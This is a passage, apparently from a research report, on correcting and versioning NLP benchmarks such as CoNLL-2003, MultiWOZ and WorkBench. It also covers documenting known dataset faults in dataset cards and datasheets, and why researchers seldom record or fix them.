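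This choice can decide whether scores rise or fall. Pooled Flair, a leading system in 2019, scored 93.1 on the original test split and 94.1 on CoNLL++ in the tests by Wang and colleagues, without any change to its training data. Reiss and colleagues ran the same system on their own version, with these F1 scores:

| Labels used for training | Original test labels | Corrected test labels |
|---|---|---|
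| Original | 93.2 | 92.6 |
| Corrected | 92.6 | 94.0 |

The system did best when the training and test labels came from the same version. The fixture lists could account for the whole drop in the top row. The test split has 5,648 names, so a system that labels the home team as a location in all 41 entries loses about 0.7 points if the test labels mark it as an organisation. One of the other two recent systems that Reiss and colleagues tested showed the same pattern. The third, based on BERT, did better on both sets of test labels after training on the corrected data.

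Rücker and Akbik trained and tested four systems on several versions of the dataset. One of them, FLERT, scored 93.9 on the original, 95.3 on CoNLL++, 94.3 on CoNLL-CODAIT and 97.0 on CleanCoNLL. A new method that beat FLERT by a point on the original would look worse than FLERT if its developers compared that score with FLERT's score on CleanCoNLL.

The higher score on CleanCoNLL suggests better labels. Rücker and Akbik examined 100 of FLERT's apparent mistakes on each version and judged that FLERT had been right in 47% of cases on the original and 6% on CleanCoNLL. However, they had done the relabelling themselves, so they were likely to agree with their own rules.

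They also point out that two datasets are called CoNLL++. In 2022, Liu and Ritter gave the name to a new collection of more recent news articles, labelled in the style of CoNLL-2003. A score "on CoNLL++" may therefore have been measured on the corrected articles from 1996 or on the newer ones. Reiss and colleagues gave their version no distinctive name, calling it "the corrected CoNLL-2003 corpus", a description that fits all five.

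### MultiWOZ from 2.0 to 2.4

MultiWOZ, a dataset of conversations about hotels, restaurants and trains, has numbered versions. *MultiWOZ 2.1* (Eric, Goel and colleagues, 2019) corrected the states, or running lists of what each customer wants, in all splits, and also merged additions that other researchers had published separately. *MultiWOZ 2.2* (Zang, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) made further corrections in all splits. *MultiWOZ 2.4* (Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz, 2021) corrected only the validation and test splits, leaving the errors in the training split to encourage methods that can cope with them.

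Ye and colleagues also compared two systems, SUMBT and TRADE, on every version. The last two columns give each system's joint goal accuracy, the percentage of turns it got fully correct.

| Version | Built on | Main changes | SUMBT | TRADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | | Original release | 48.8 | 48.6 |
| 2.1 | 2.0 | 32% of state annotations, across 40% of turns | 49.0 | 45.6 |
| 2.2 | 2.1 | States in 17.3% of customer turns | 49.7 | 46.6 |
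| 2.3 | 2.1 | Mainly labels for the purpose of each turn | 52.9 | 49.2 |
| 2.4 | 2.1 | States in 41% of validation and test turns | 61.9 | 55.1 |

The two systems were level on version 2.0 and almost seven points apart on 2.4. Version 2.4 builds on 2.1, not on 2.2 or 2.3, although readers might assume from the numbering that each version improves on the one before.

The share of annotations changed also depends on the unit. Version 2.4 changes 41% of turns but only about 2% of individual values, because most fields in a state are empty. A release note should therefore give the unit along with the percentage.

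Version numbers did not make results comparable, because researchers also cleaned the data privately. According to Ye and colleagues, TRADE used its own script to fix some common errors, SimpleTOD cleaned part of the test split, and TripPy used a list of equivalent values. Two published scores on MultiWOZ 2.1 could therefore be based on different test labels. Zang and colleagues describe a similar problem with the programs that researchers wrote to find where in a conversation each value occurs. They added standard markings of these positions to version 2.2 so that everyone could use the same ones.

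When Ye and colleagues compared eight systems on versions 2.1 and 2.4, SOM-DST rose from fifth place to second and SimpleTOD fell from fourth to seventh. Clean-up that teams had already done privately may explain part of the change in rankings. SAVN, which already corrected for variant spellings, gained less than 6 points from the new labels, while STAR gained 17.

The versions also differ in what counts as a correct answer. If a conversation mentions both "18:00" and "6 pm", version 2.2 can accept either. Ye and colleagues object that no list of variants can be complete and that some variants are ambiguous, since "Peking" could be short for a restaurant or a university. They therefore chose one form for each value in version 2.4. Both policies are defensible, but moving from 2.2 to 2.4 changes the scoring as well as the labels.

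### Version numbers and change records

The builder should keep every released version available and unchanged, and give any altered file a new version number. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports that, without this rule, several copies of Iris, a small table of flower measurements that researchers have used for decades, circulated under the same name with different measurements. It took years for anyone to notice, so many published scores on Iris may not be comparable.

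A release should also name the version it started from, as MultiWOZ 2.4 shows. This matters even more for datasets that keep changing. Rücker and Akbik invite other researchers to submit corrections to CleanCoNLL through its public repository. This is a good way to find remaining errors, but a paper that uses the data then has to cite a fixed release, because the labels may change later.

Further releases are usually necessary. The makers of BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, published an updated development set in November 2025 after a review by doctoral students and engineers. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, had found 68 errors in a random sample of 200 items from the earlier set. The update left 47 of them uncorrected, so at least 23% of the sampled items were still wrong.

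Along with the data, the builder should publish a record that gives the old value, the new value and the reason for each change. Zhang (2026), in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, provides a good model. The original benchmark has 1,082 questions about long PDF documents, and Zhang changed 106 of them. The record sorts the changes by type:

| Problem | Changes |
|---|---|
| The recorded answer is wrong | 26 |
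| The question is faulty, for example because it names the wrong year | 19 |
| The question is ambiguous | 19 |
| The recorded answer is incomplete | 16 |
| The document contains an answer, but the key says it does not | 14 |
| The collection has the wrong document | 10 |
| The key gives an answer that the document does not support | 2 |

Nearly every entry includes a quotation from the document or a calculation. One question asks how much Amazon's allowance for returned goods changed from 2016 to 2017. The answer in the original key was 60.3%, but the allowance fell from 156 to 62, so the right answer is −60.3%. Readers can check this and reject a correction they disagree with. Thirteen entries from the first round of review have no reason, and are marked that way in their notes. Zhang also lists about 95 answers that a capable system flagged but that nobody could prove wrong, and leaves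 them unchanged.

A record is useful partly because corrections can introduce new faults. One question asked for a company's "total debt" without specifying whether leases counted. Zhang reworded it to cover all debt and all leases, then noticed that this wording also included $41 million of short-term borrowing that the original answer left out. The final version names the exact balance-sheet lines.

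Records also help when the original rules are inconsistent. For one brochure, the answer key gives 0 as the number of dogs and cats on a page but marks a similar question about sunglasses as unanswerable. Zhang wrote a rule for such cases. If the page or picture exists and plainly lacks the thing asked about, the revised key accepts both "none" and "not answerable". If the page itself is missing, only "not answerable" is correct. Zhang applied the rule to all 208 questions marked unanswerable and changed 14 of them.

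Correctors who want to change a rule that others may prefer to keep can release both versions. Rücker and Akbik did this for adjectives. Under the CoNLL-2003 rules, "Italian" in "Italian team mate" belongs in the "miscellaneous" category, but its Wikipedia link leads to the national football team, which suggests an organisation. Their main release follows the original rule, and a second set of labels follows the links. Reiss and colleagues published a full list of the errors they found, with notes, and a script that applies the corrections. A similar list and script would let users accept the repaired mistakes and leave out the new rule for national teams, provided the list distinguished the two.

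### Running the same models on both versions

Readers can compare old and new scores only if someone has run the same model on both versions. Styles and Miller (2026), in *WorkBench Revisited*, did this for a benchmark of 690 office tasks, such as sending emails and moving meetings. They corrected faults that had unfairly lowered models' scores. In one task, no meeting could end after 6 pm, but the answer key had one ending at 6.30 pm, so a model that refused to move the meeting got no credit. GPT-4 completed 49% of the tasks on the old version and 57% on the corrected one. Because the model was the same, the eight-point difference comes from the corrections.

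The wording or answer key changed in only 56 tasks. Changes to the scoring affected others, bringing the total to about 90 to 95, or 14% of the benchmark. An eight-point gain from so few tasks means that GPT-4 had been failing many of them because of faults in the tasks or their scoring.

Styles and Miller warn that scores from 2024 and 2026 are not directly comparable, yet their headline comparison is between GPT-4's published 43% from 2024 and Claude Fable 5's 98%, a gap of 55 points. The gap is 41 points if we use GPT-4's 57% on the corrected tasks, which gives a fairer estimate of how much models have improved. The remaining difference, between 43% and 49% on the old tasks, may come from how they ran the model.

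They report old and new scores for only one model, so their comparison cannot show whether the corrections changed the ranking. A corrector should rerun several models, including weak ones. Eric and colleagues reran five systems and found that all scored two to four points lower on MultiWOZ 2.1 than on 2.0. The order stayed the same, but the gap between second and third place shrank from 2.1 points to 0.1. Eric and colleagues suspect one cause was the larger number of fields labelled to show that the customer had no preference, which systems often left empty.

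It is also better to change one thing at a time. Zhang replaced exact matching with a language model that judges whether two answers mean the same thing. This is an improvement, because exact matching rejected "1,358,000" when the answer key had "1358000". But Zhang made this change together with the corrections and doesn't report any system's scores on both versions, so users know that the new scores will be higher but not how much of the increase comes from the corrected answers.

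Old models are often hard to run. Reiss and colleagues planned to test the ten best recent systems on CoNLL-2003 but could reproduce only three. They could rescore the 16 entries in the original 2003 contest 17 years later, without having the systems, because the contest's archive contains every system's output. Researchers who publish their model's outputs along with its score allow others to rescore it after correcting the dataset.

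Rescoring the contest entries also shows why people who correct a dataset should publish every result. Reiss and colleagues state that the ranking did not change, but their detailed scores show that the fifth and sixth entries swapped places and the eighth fell to tenth. The score differences are well under a point, so the broad conclusion holds, but readers need the full list of scores to confirm this.

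### How widely people use corrected versions

Rueda and colleagues call CoNLL++ the most widely adopted corrected test set for CoNLL-2003, and say that the overwhelming majority of new systems still train on the original data. They give no counts for either claim. Reiss and colleagues report that more than 2,300 papers had cited the original dataset by 2020, but that figure does not show which labels those papers used.

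Counting the papers that used each version would be difficult, because a search for "CoNLL++" finds papers about two datasets and CoNLL-CODAIT had no name of its own to search for. Longjohn and colleagues recommend giving each dataset a permanent identifier, such as a DOI, that papers can cite. If every version had its own identifier, anyone could count the papers that used it.

One case from outside language research suggests that a correction can go largely unnoticed. The documentation for a widely used table of German bank customers mixed up the meanings of eight variables. For example, it listed the code for renting a home as the code for owning one. The statistician Ulrike Groemping traced the original sources and published a corrected dataset in 2019 under a new name, South German Credit. Longjohn and colleagues report that machine-learning researchers have nonetheless widely used the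 original. A new name distinguishes the two versions, but people who download the old one may never learn that the other exists. The page for the old version therefore needs a prominent link to the correction.

### When to retire a dataset

Correcting individual items makes sense if the task and most of the items are sound, but it does not help if the data suit a different task. For example, removing the unsupported statements from CNN/DailyMail would not turn its bullet points into good summaries. This strongly supports the call to retire the dataset from summarisation research. The dataset still suits fill-in-the-blank questions, so a deprecation notice should specify that it applies to summarisation.

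Other datasets have faults that make any use objectionable. Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures from the internet, contained offensive content, so its makers withdrew it and asked people to stop using it. Sometimes only part of a dataset is beyond repair. Zhang removed ten questions about a document that was missing from the collection, since no system could have answered them.

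A benchmark can also lose its value without containing errors. The WorkBench tasks and answers have been public since 2024, and Styles and Miller acknowledge that they cannot tell improvement from memorisation. Correcting the answer key cannot solve this. They propose adding tasks they would never publish. A milder step than deprecation is to keep a test available but stop using it for current comparisons, as Artificial Analysis did when it replaced Humanity's Last Exam in its main index.

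Dataset makers have no standard procedure for deprecating a dataset. Longjohn and colleagues cite a study of six prominent datasets that had been withdrawn, three of them without any reason given. Where notices exist, they are scattered across news articles, conference papers and laboratory websites. People often keep using deprecated datasets, even in peer-reviewed papers, and may not know about the withdrawal.

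A useful notice gives the date, the reason, the uses it covers and a replacement if there is one. It should also include instructions for handling existing copies and datasets built from the original. Longjohn and colleagues propose that repositories, the websites where people download datasets, require a standard report of this kind. The repository would keep the report and the original description at the dataset's permanent address, even after removing the data. Papers with Code, a site that listed datasets and results, put a warning at the top of its page for Tiny Images.

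Repositories can also help with corrections. They can assign a new version number whenever a file changes, require a note on what changed and why, collect users' error reports in one place, and ask for a named person who will answer questions about the data. Some general repositories, including Zenodo and Mendeley, see their role as storage and do not review uploads. Longjohn and colleagues accept that it is unclear what would persuade repositories to do more. Even an active repository cannot control copies that people have already downloaded, but a notice at the original address at least gives reviewers of a new paper somewhere to check.

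## Writing down what is known about a dataset

Researchers are unlikely to search for papers that criticise a dataset before downloading it, so the best place to record a known fault is the description on the download page. Several standard formats exist for these descriptions, but most suit the dataset's builders, who write before anyone else has used the data.

### What each format covers

Bender and Friedman introduced data statements in 2018 so that language researchers would describe whose language a dataset contains. Gebru and colleagues designed datasheets for data of any kind. In 2021, McMillan-Major and colleagues described the data cards of GEM, a collection of text-generation tasks. Hugging Face, a website where people share datasets and models, offers a similar template for its dataset cards. Croissant is a machine-readable metadata format, so a program can look up a dataset's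 licence or languages without interpreting prose. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 fields in the current version of Croissant.

| Format | What it covers | Who fills it in, and when | Where a fault found later could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data statement | Reasons for choosing the texts, language variety, background of speakers and annotators | The builders, often in the paper that introduces the data | No dedicated field |
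| Datasheet | Motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution, maintenance | The builders, before release | Questions on errata, updates and contributions |
| GEM data card | Intended use, sources, checking and filtering, personal information, social context | Whoever adds the dataset to GEM | Answers on checking, filtering and known biases |
| Hugging Face dataset card | Description, structure, creation, considerations for use, licence and citation | Usually whoever uploads the dataset; others can propose changes | "Other Known Limitations" |
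| Croissant | 10 descriptive fields and 20 on responsible AI | Websites generate some fields from the files; the builders supply the rest | Fields for limitations, biases and maintenance |

A card written years after a dataset's release can include what people have learned since. One example is GEM's *xsum* card. GEM appeared three years after XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Laura Perez-Beltrachini, who was not one of XSum's creators, wrote the original card, and Sebastian Gehrmann later extended it. The card describes the text as "not validated", which is a useful warning because a program extracted the dataset's references from web pages.

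Hugging Face's template has the clearest place for a fault like SNLI's, since it gives annotation artefacts as an example under "Other Known Limitations". Croissant has no field for errata. A user could add a new fault under limitations, but a program could not distinguish it from one the builders knew about at release.

Even simple fields can be unclear. Arda and colleagues' annotators disagreed about whether a dataset's "publisher" is the website that hosts it, the conference that accepted its paper, or the builders' employer.

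### Answers that go out of date

A datasheet includes questions about whether there is an erratum and how other people can contribute. A builder who fills it in before release will normally answer that there is no erratum. This is true at the time, but someone reading it years later may conclude that nobody has found a fault.

SNLI, released in 2015, shows how quickly such an answer can become misleading. In his lecture slides *Natural Language Inference*, Potts, one of the dataset's makers, credits a student on his course with noticing in 2016 that models did well when given only the hypotheses. Several groups published the finding in 2018. The question's wording adds to the problem, because the artefact does not make any individual SNLI item wrong, and a careful builder could still answer today that there is no erratum.

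Where builders publish a datasheet also affects whether anyone can update it. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,027 mathematical problems about wireless communication, with the datasheet in an appendix. If a user later finds a wrong answer, the published appendix will not change. A better answer to the datasheet's erratum question gives a date and links to a page that the builders can edit, such as "No errors reported by 1 March 2025. Later reports are on this page."

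### What the cards of familiar datasets record

In May 2025, the limitations section of Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for SNLI* mentioned the dataset's best-known fault, annotation artefacts, and gave the accuracy of three classifiers that used only the hypotheses (69%, 67% and 63%). It did not mention that guessing would score about 33%, so a newcomer could not judge how serious the problem was. It also did not list the affected items or give any advice.

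The same card wrongly defines label 0 as meaning that the hypothesis entails the premise, when it should mean that the premise entails the hypothesis. The direction matters because "A dog is running" entails "An animal is running", but an animal that is running need not be a dog.

XSum's card was far worse. In May 2024, the limitations section of Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "xsum"* contained only the placeholder "More Information Needed", four years after Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in most of the references they checked. The sample item paired the document "some-body" with the summary "some-sentence". The card listed the licence as unknown, while GEM's card names a Creative Commons licence. It also didn't mention the version of XSum in TensorFlow's online dataset catalogue, which has "web contents" removed. Information about XSum was therefore scattered across at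 least three websites and the research literature.

The card for one corrected version of CoNLL-2003, the name-recognition dataset, described the correction but little else. In April 2024, Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "conllpp"* gave the share of test sentences with corrected labels, showed one correction and made clear that the training and development data were unchanged. Its sections on annotation and limitations were empty, and it did not mention that the correctors had kept the inconsistent labels in fixture lists or that other corrected versions exist.

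### A model entry for the SNLI artefact

A useful entry describes the fault, how researchers measured it, which items it affects and what users should do about it. It also cites sources and gives a date. An entry for SNLI could read as follows.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fault | Many hypotheses contain clues to their label, such as negation in contradictions. A model can use these clues without the premise. The fault does not make individual labels wrong. |
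| Measurement | Classifiers trained and tested on hypotheses alone predict 67% to 69% of test labels. Always choosing the most common label scores 34%. |
| Items affected | SNLI 1.0, all splits. The clues are weak and spread over many words, so there is no complete list. A "hard" test subset contains the roughly one third of items that one such classifier got wrong. |
| What to do | Report accuracy on the hard subset as well as on the full test set. Do not treat a high overall score as proof that a system compares the two sentences. Run the same test on any dataset built from SNLI. |
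| Status | Not corrected in SNLI 1.0. Relabelling would not remove the clues. |
| Sources | Gururangan and colleagues, 2018; Poliak and colleagues, 2018 |
| Date of entry | 5 December 2026 |

Most of this already exists somewhere. The hard subset, for instance, is on the Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* page, which also links to the Hugging Face card. The card doesn't link to the subset, so people who start at Hugging Face may never find it.

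What to record about the affected items depends on the kind of fault. For wrong labels, the record should list the item numbers with the old and new answers. For a coverage gap, it should name what is missing, such as telephone conversation in SNLI. For unsupported content in XSum, it should give the rate, the question the annotators answered and the size of the sample they checked.

### Proposing an entry on someone else's card

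Anyone with an account can propose a change to a Hugging Face card. The card is a text file called README.md, stored with the data, and proposals appear under the dataset's "Community" tab. The steps for SNLI would be:

1. Read the current card, the open proposals and the dataset's own website, in case someone has already reported the fault.
2. Edit only the section on known limitations. Put unrelated corrections, such as the reversed definition of entailment, in a separate proposal so that a dispute over one does not delay the other.
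3. Submit the edit as a pull request, which is a proposed change that the maintainers can accept or reject. The site shows them a line-by-line comparison with the old text.
4. In the accompanying message, link to the evidence and to any list of affected items, and explain how to repeat the measurement.
5. Email the dataset's makers as well. The Stanford page invites comments and questions, and the people who maintain a card may not be the people who built the data.
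6. If nobody replies, publish the entry with your own paper or code and link to it from the open proposal.
7. Once the maintainers accept the change, send it to other websites that describe the same dataset.

Maintainers have accepted several proposed edits to file formats and metadata in Hugging Face's *stanfordnlp/snli* repository, according to its change history. These edits were technical, and at least some came from Hugging Face staff, so they are weak evidence of how maintainers would respond to an outsider's report of a fault.

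### How complete documentation is

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024), the largest study of dataset cards, found that only 7,433 of the 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023 had a card with any text. These 7,433 datasets accounted for 95% of all downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% had text in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. The study cannot show whether popular datasets attract people willing to write documentation or good documentation attracts users.

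In the 100 most downloaded dataset cards, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up 2.1% of the text. Yang and colleagues identified sections by their exact titles, so they would have missed limitations described under another heading. Where the section existed, it was fairly substantial, averaging about 98 words.

In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first published in 2023), Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin looked for specific facts instead of headings. They took most of their questions from datasheets and checked whether the answers were on the download pages of 25 popular datasets each from Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine repository.

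None of the 100 pages had an erratum or explained what happens to older versions. Recommended uses appeared on 62% of the pages, but uses to avoid on only 2%. The missing errata do not mean that the data were sound, since researchers had already published serious criticisms of the reference summaries in CNN/DailyMail, the dataset with the most complete page.

Documentation depended heavily on the website. Every OpenML and UC Irvine page described the licence, compared with 48% of those on Hugging Face. All 25 Hugging Face pages offered a way to contribute, compared with one of the 75 pages elsewhere. Rondina and colleagues conclude that people tend to supply information when a website has a field for it. If so, adding an erratum field to the download page would be an easy improvement.

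Arda and colleagues examined dataset papers, not cards. They used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to fill in the 30 Croissant fields for 602 papers, and people checked the results for 102 of them. On average, each paper covered 19.2 of the 30 fields. The table shows some of the fields that were most often missing, with limitations for comparison.

| Information | Checked by people (102 papers) | Model only (500 papers) |
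|---|---|---|
| How the builders handled missing data | 13% | 5% |
| Licence | 24% | 19% |
| When they collected the data | 26% | 21% |
| Personal or sensitive information | 30% | 26% |
| Who the annotators were | 43% | 30% |
| Plan for maintenance | 51% | 35% |
| Number of annotations per item | 57% | 41% |
| Known biases | 74% | 49% |
| Known limitations | 95% | 90% |

The low figures do not all reflect poor documentation, since a licence may be on the download page instead of in the paper, and some datasets have no missing values to handle. The right-hand column also reflects the model's mistakes. On whether a dataset receives regular updates, the model-only records have an answer for 8% of papers, while the checked records have one for all of them.

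Nearly all the papers discuss limitations, but only those the builders knew about at the time of writing. A maintenance plan matters more for faults found later, and half of the checked papers had no such plan.

### Filled-in sections and useful ones

A section of a dataset card is useful if it helps readers decide whether or how to use the data. Yang and colleagues quote one card's warning that "errors, omissions and inconsistencies are expected". This would count as a description of limitations in a completeness check, but readers cannot act on it without knowing what kind of errors to expect or how many.

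Li and colleagues report that 766 of their 800 test problems come from papers that also supplied training problems, which could make the test too easy for a model trained on the data. They identify the 34 problems without this overlap, so users can score them separately. They also name the two language models that helped to build the dataset and leave them out of comparisons. Their expert reviewers agreed poorly on which problems to include, with a kappa of only 0.16. Publishing that figure makes the dataset look worse, but users can see from it that they shouldn't rely on the experts' screening alone.

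### Conference rules

Conferences can require documentation because researchers want their papers accepted. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) traces how NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has tightened its rules. In its datasets track, NeurIPS encouraged datasheets and data statements from 2021, required a valid licence from 2022 and required Croissant metadata from 2025. According to Arda and colleagues, every dataset submission for 2026 also had to include Croissant's responsible-AI fields.

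Other conferences asked for less, at least until 2025. The main language-processing conferences encouraged authors to complete a form on responsible research, and the speech conference Interspeech introduced a checklist in 2024. Winata and colleagues found no such requirement at the machine-learning conferences ICML and ICLR or at the main computer-vision conferences.

Complying with the rules takes work, and 16% of authors who answered the track's survey after NeurIPS 2025 reported difficulties with submission, mainly in hosting the data and generating the Croissant file. It is less clear whether the rules improve the data. Winata and colleagues found that, in 100 NeurIPS submissions, accepted and rejected papers described annotation guidelines at similar rates. They take this as a sign that the policy reaches all authors, but it could also mean that reviewers gave the descriptions little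 weight.

NeurIPS also has a general checklist with a question about whether new datasets are well documented. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, with a short justification, when they submit the paper. Most outside users haven't seen the data by then, so even an honest "yes" can't cover faults that those users find later. A conference could ask for a permanent address for error reports and a named person to handle them, which would still be useful years later.

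### Drafting documentation with language models

Language models can do much of the tedious work of documenting a dataset. When people checked Claude Sonnet 4.5's Croissant entries against the papers, 83.4% of their ratings were "correct". Of the ratings that reported a problem, 43.0% concerned incomplete answers, 19.5% information in the wrong field and 9.7% invented content, so only about 1.6% of all ratings reported invented content. Reviewers should therefore spend more time looking for omissions than for inventions.

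Arda and colleagues then compared 24 systems on 88 of the checked papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the whole paper and a single prompt, scored highest, at 0.709 out of 1. Systems that split the job into several steps did worse and left 11% to 15% of the documented responsible-AI fields empty, compared with 2.4% for the single prompt. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores probably understate what is now possible.

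People who check a draft may also accept too much of it. For ten papers, the researchers repeated the checking with drafts by GPT-5.4 instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.673 to 0.930, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.824 to 0.634. The checkers had evidently kept much of whichever draft they saw. Some of this is harmless, because two differently worded answers can both be right. But builders should write down the most important limitations themselves before they look at a model's draft.

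These systems also work mainly from the paper that introduces the dataset, so they cannot report faults that others found later. A tool for updating old cards would have to search the papers that cite the dataset, and someone would have to check that each criticism applies to the version on the download page.

### Scoring the quality of documentation

Winata and colleagues argue that datasheets describe a dataset without measuring its quality. They propose DataRubrics, a scheme that classifies a dataset on ten points, including its sources, annotators, guidelines, quality checks and languages. Each judgement must come with a reason and a reference to the relevant passage in the paper, which makes it easier to challenge than a ticked box. A person or a language model can apply the scheme.

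The judgements are not yet reliable. Experts classified 100 NeurIPS papers, and a second expert reviewed each result. When the researchers rechecked 100 of these judgements with GPT-4.1 mini's help, 26% were still wrong. Many of the mistakes came from confusing annotations by people with annotations by models, and the automatic ratings contained similar mistakes.

A more basic limit is that DataRubrics assesses what a paper reports about the work, not the items in the dataset. BIRD, the database-query benchmark, would do well on quality checks despite the many errors Jin and Zhu found in it. A documentation score therefore cannot replace checking a random sample of the data.

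### When one card covers many languages

A card can describe a whole dataset accurately and still mislead people who need only one part of it. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, August 2026) examines datasets that developers use to make language models recognise or refuse harmful content. It assesses each language in a dataset as a separate slice and covers 25 slices in Hausa, Swahili and French.

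One of the datasets, XTremeSpeech, has a full data statement, and its builders recruited local fact-checkers as annotators. But the builders reported a kappa of only 0.13 for the Kenyan annotators' agreement on how to classify hateful passages. Onuoha and colleagues suspect that the categories, which the builders had designed for comparing countries, did not match distinctions that Kenyan annotators make. Users who want Swahili labels need the agreement figure more than a description of the whole collection.

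A second dataset, UbuntuGuard, allows a more direct comparison because its builders used the same process to translate material into Hausa and Swahili. They set a minimum translation quality score of 70.

| Material | Hausa | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 93.31 | 96.99 |
| Policy documents | 66.37 | 93.30 |

A collection covering ten African languages includes Hausa policy documents even though they scored below the builders' own minimum. The scores come from an automatic measure, which may be less reliable for formal Hausa. For each language, one native speaker also reviewed 20 pairs of texts, too few to settle the question.

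Sometimes the released data do not match the description. The paper for TukaBench, a test of whether models resist harmful requests, describes 986 Hausa items, but Onuoha and colleagues found only 300 in the release. A user could discover this only by counting the items in the files.

Only one person assessed each slice, so some of the study's severity ratings are open to dispute, but the figures above come from the datasets' own papers and files. Onuoha and colleagues recommend a table with a row for each language, showing the number of items, how the builders produced them and how well annotators agreed. Only 6 of the 25 slices had a published agreement figure. Builders who have a good reason to leave it out, such as sparing a second annotator from reading abusive messages, can give that reason in the table.

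## Why known problems are seldom recorded or corrected

Card templates and conference rules help only if people who find a fault write it down. Gehrmann and colleagues reviewed 66 papers on text generation from three 2021 conferences (ACL, EMNLP and INLG). Nineteen discussed problems with their data, three released a repaired dataset, and one added to a dataset's documentation.

### How the 66-paper count worked

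The researchers chose papers whose titles mentioned a text-generation task and dropped any that reported no results from a model. One researcher then read each paper and answered a list of yes-or-no questions, including three about faults in the data.

| Question | Yes | No | Left out | What earned a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper discuss or identify issues with the data? | 19 | 47 | 0 | At least a mention of problematic artefacts, or of what or whom the data represent |
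| Does it add to the documentation, or create some? | 1 | 58 | 7 | A data card, or a mention of an update to the original documentation |
| Does it address the issues and release an updated version? | 3 | 10 | 53 | Updated data, or a program that loads them |

The totals differ because the researchers left out papers to which a question did not apply. The question about updated versions covered only papers that had pointed out a problem, and it excluded papers that introduced a dataset, which presumably explains why it covers 13 papers rather than 19. It is unclear from the instructions why seven papers are missing from the question about documentation.

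A paper could get a yes on the first question just by mentioning whom the data represent, so some of the 19 may have found nothing that belonged on a dataset card. A card for a new dataset also counted as documentation, so the single yes on that question does not prove that anyone updated an existing card. Gehrmann and colleagues call their results upper bounds because they checked whether something was present, not how good it was. However, they would have missed any fault that a researcher reported to a dataset's maintainers but did not mention in the paper.

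The counts are also small. If the papers were a random sample, one in 59 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, and three in 13 with anything from under 10% to about half. We can conclude that few of these papers added to documentation, but the share that repaired their data is very uncertain. Gehrmann and colleagues rely only on the overall trends because a single person judged each paper.

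The survey covers one year and one subfield, and nobody appears to have repeated it. Later studies of download pages confirm that the records are sparse. Rondina and colleagues, for example, found no erratum on any of 100 pages. These studies cannot show how many people knew of a fault and did not report it.

### Credit for data work

Researchers have offered at least six explanations, and the evidence for them varies in kind.

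| Explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Data work earns little credit | Interviews, and counts of conference submissions |
| Reviewers expect results on the standard dataset | Mostly argument, with one indirect count |
| Corrected data make old scores hard to compare | Measured changes in scores, but only argument about how researchers respond |
| Research concentrates on a few datasets | Counts |
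| Nobody is responsible for a dataset after its release | Argument and individual cases |
| There is no agreed place to report a fault | Argument, anecdotes and counts of download pages |

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners for *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, whose title quotes one of them. Many said that data work was slow and hard to get recognised, whereas models led to publications, citations and jobs. Their courses had used small, clean datasets and had not taught them how to document data.

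The interviews are good evidence of how the interviewees saw their incentives, but only 5 of the 53 worked on language processing and only 9 worked in universities. Most were building systems for fields such as health and farming, often with data they had collected themselves. Their reasons for neglecting documentation may differ from those of a researcher who finds wrong labels in somebody else's benchmark.

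*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 responses to a checklist that the main language-processing conferences required with paper submissions in 2020 and 2021. About 44% of the submissions had collected new data, and their acceptance rate was 5.1 percentage points lower than that of the rest. Submissions that described how they collected their data also had a below-average acceptance rate, so poor descriptions of the data do not explain the gap.

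Magnusson and colleagues suspect that reviewers value models more than data, but suggest that dataset papers may also be harder to reproduce. The figures cannot separate reviewers' preferences from differences between the papers. They are also only indirect evidence about corrections, since collecting new data is different work from repairing old data.

Rogers and Augenstein (2020) argue in *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?* that reviewers' task is poorly defined and forces them to compare very different kinds of paper. Gehrmann and colleagues cite them for the view that papers presenting datasets and other resources are underappreciated. The gap in acceptance rates is consistent with that view.

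Lack of credit plausibly explains why few people spend months correcting a dataset, but it explains less well why researchers who have already described a fault in their own paper do not copy the description to the dataset's card.

### Standard datasets and comparable scores

Researchers who switch to a corrected dataset may have trouble with reviewers. Gehrmann and colleagues argue that reviewers hesitate to accept claims about a model without results on the standard datasets, even if those datasets are flawed. The Gradient's *How Can We Improve Peer Review in NLP?* describes shortcuts that overworked reviewers take, such as rejecting a paper because it lacks a state-of-the-art result, meaning a score better than any before it. Researchers can claim such a result only on a test that others have already used.

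These arguments come from people who know the review process, but they are not based on measurements of it. In the 66-paper survey, 34 of 55 papers gave no reason for their choice of datasets, or said only that earlier work had used them. This could reflect pressure from reviewers or simple habit. A better test would be to give some reviewers a paper with results on the original data, give others the same paper with results on the corrected data, and compare their ratings.

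Correcting a dataset also makes new scores hard to compare with old ones, as happened with E2E. It is unknown how many researchers keep using faulty data for this reason. But a warning on a dataset card leaves scores comparable, so concern about comparability cannot explain why 58 of 59 papers added nothing to the documentation.

### Concentration on a few datasets

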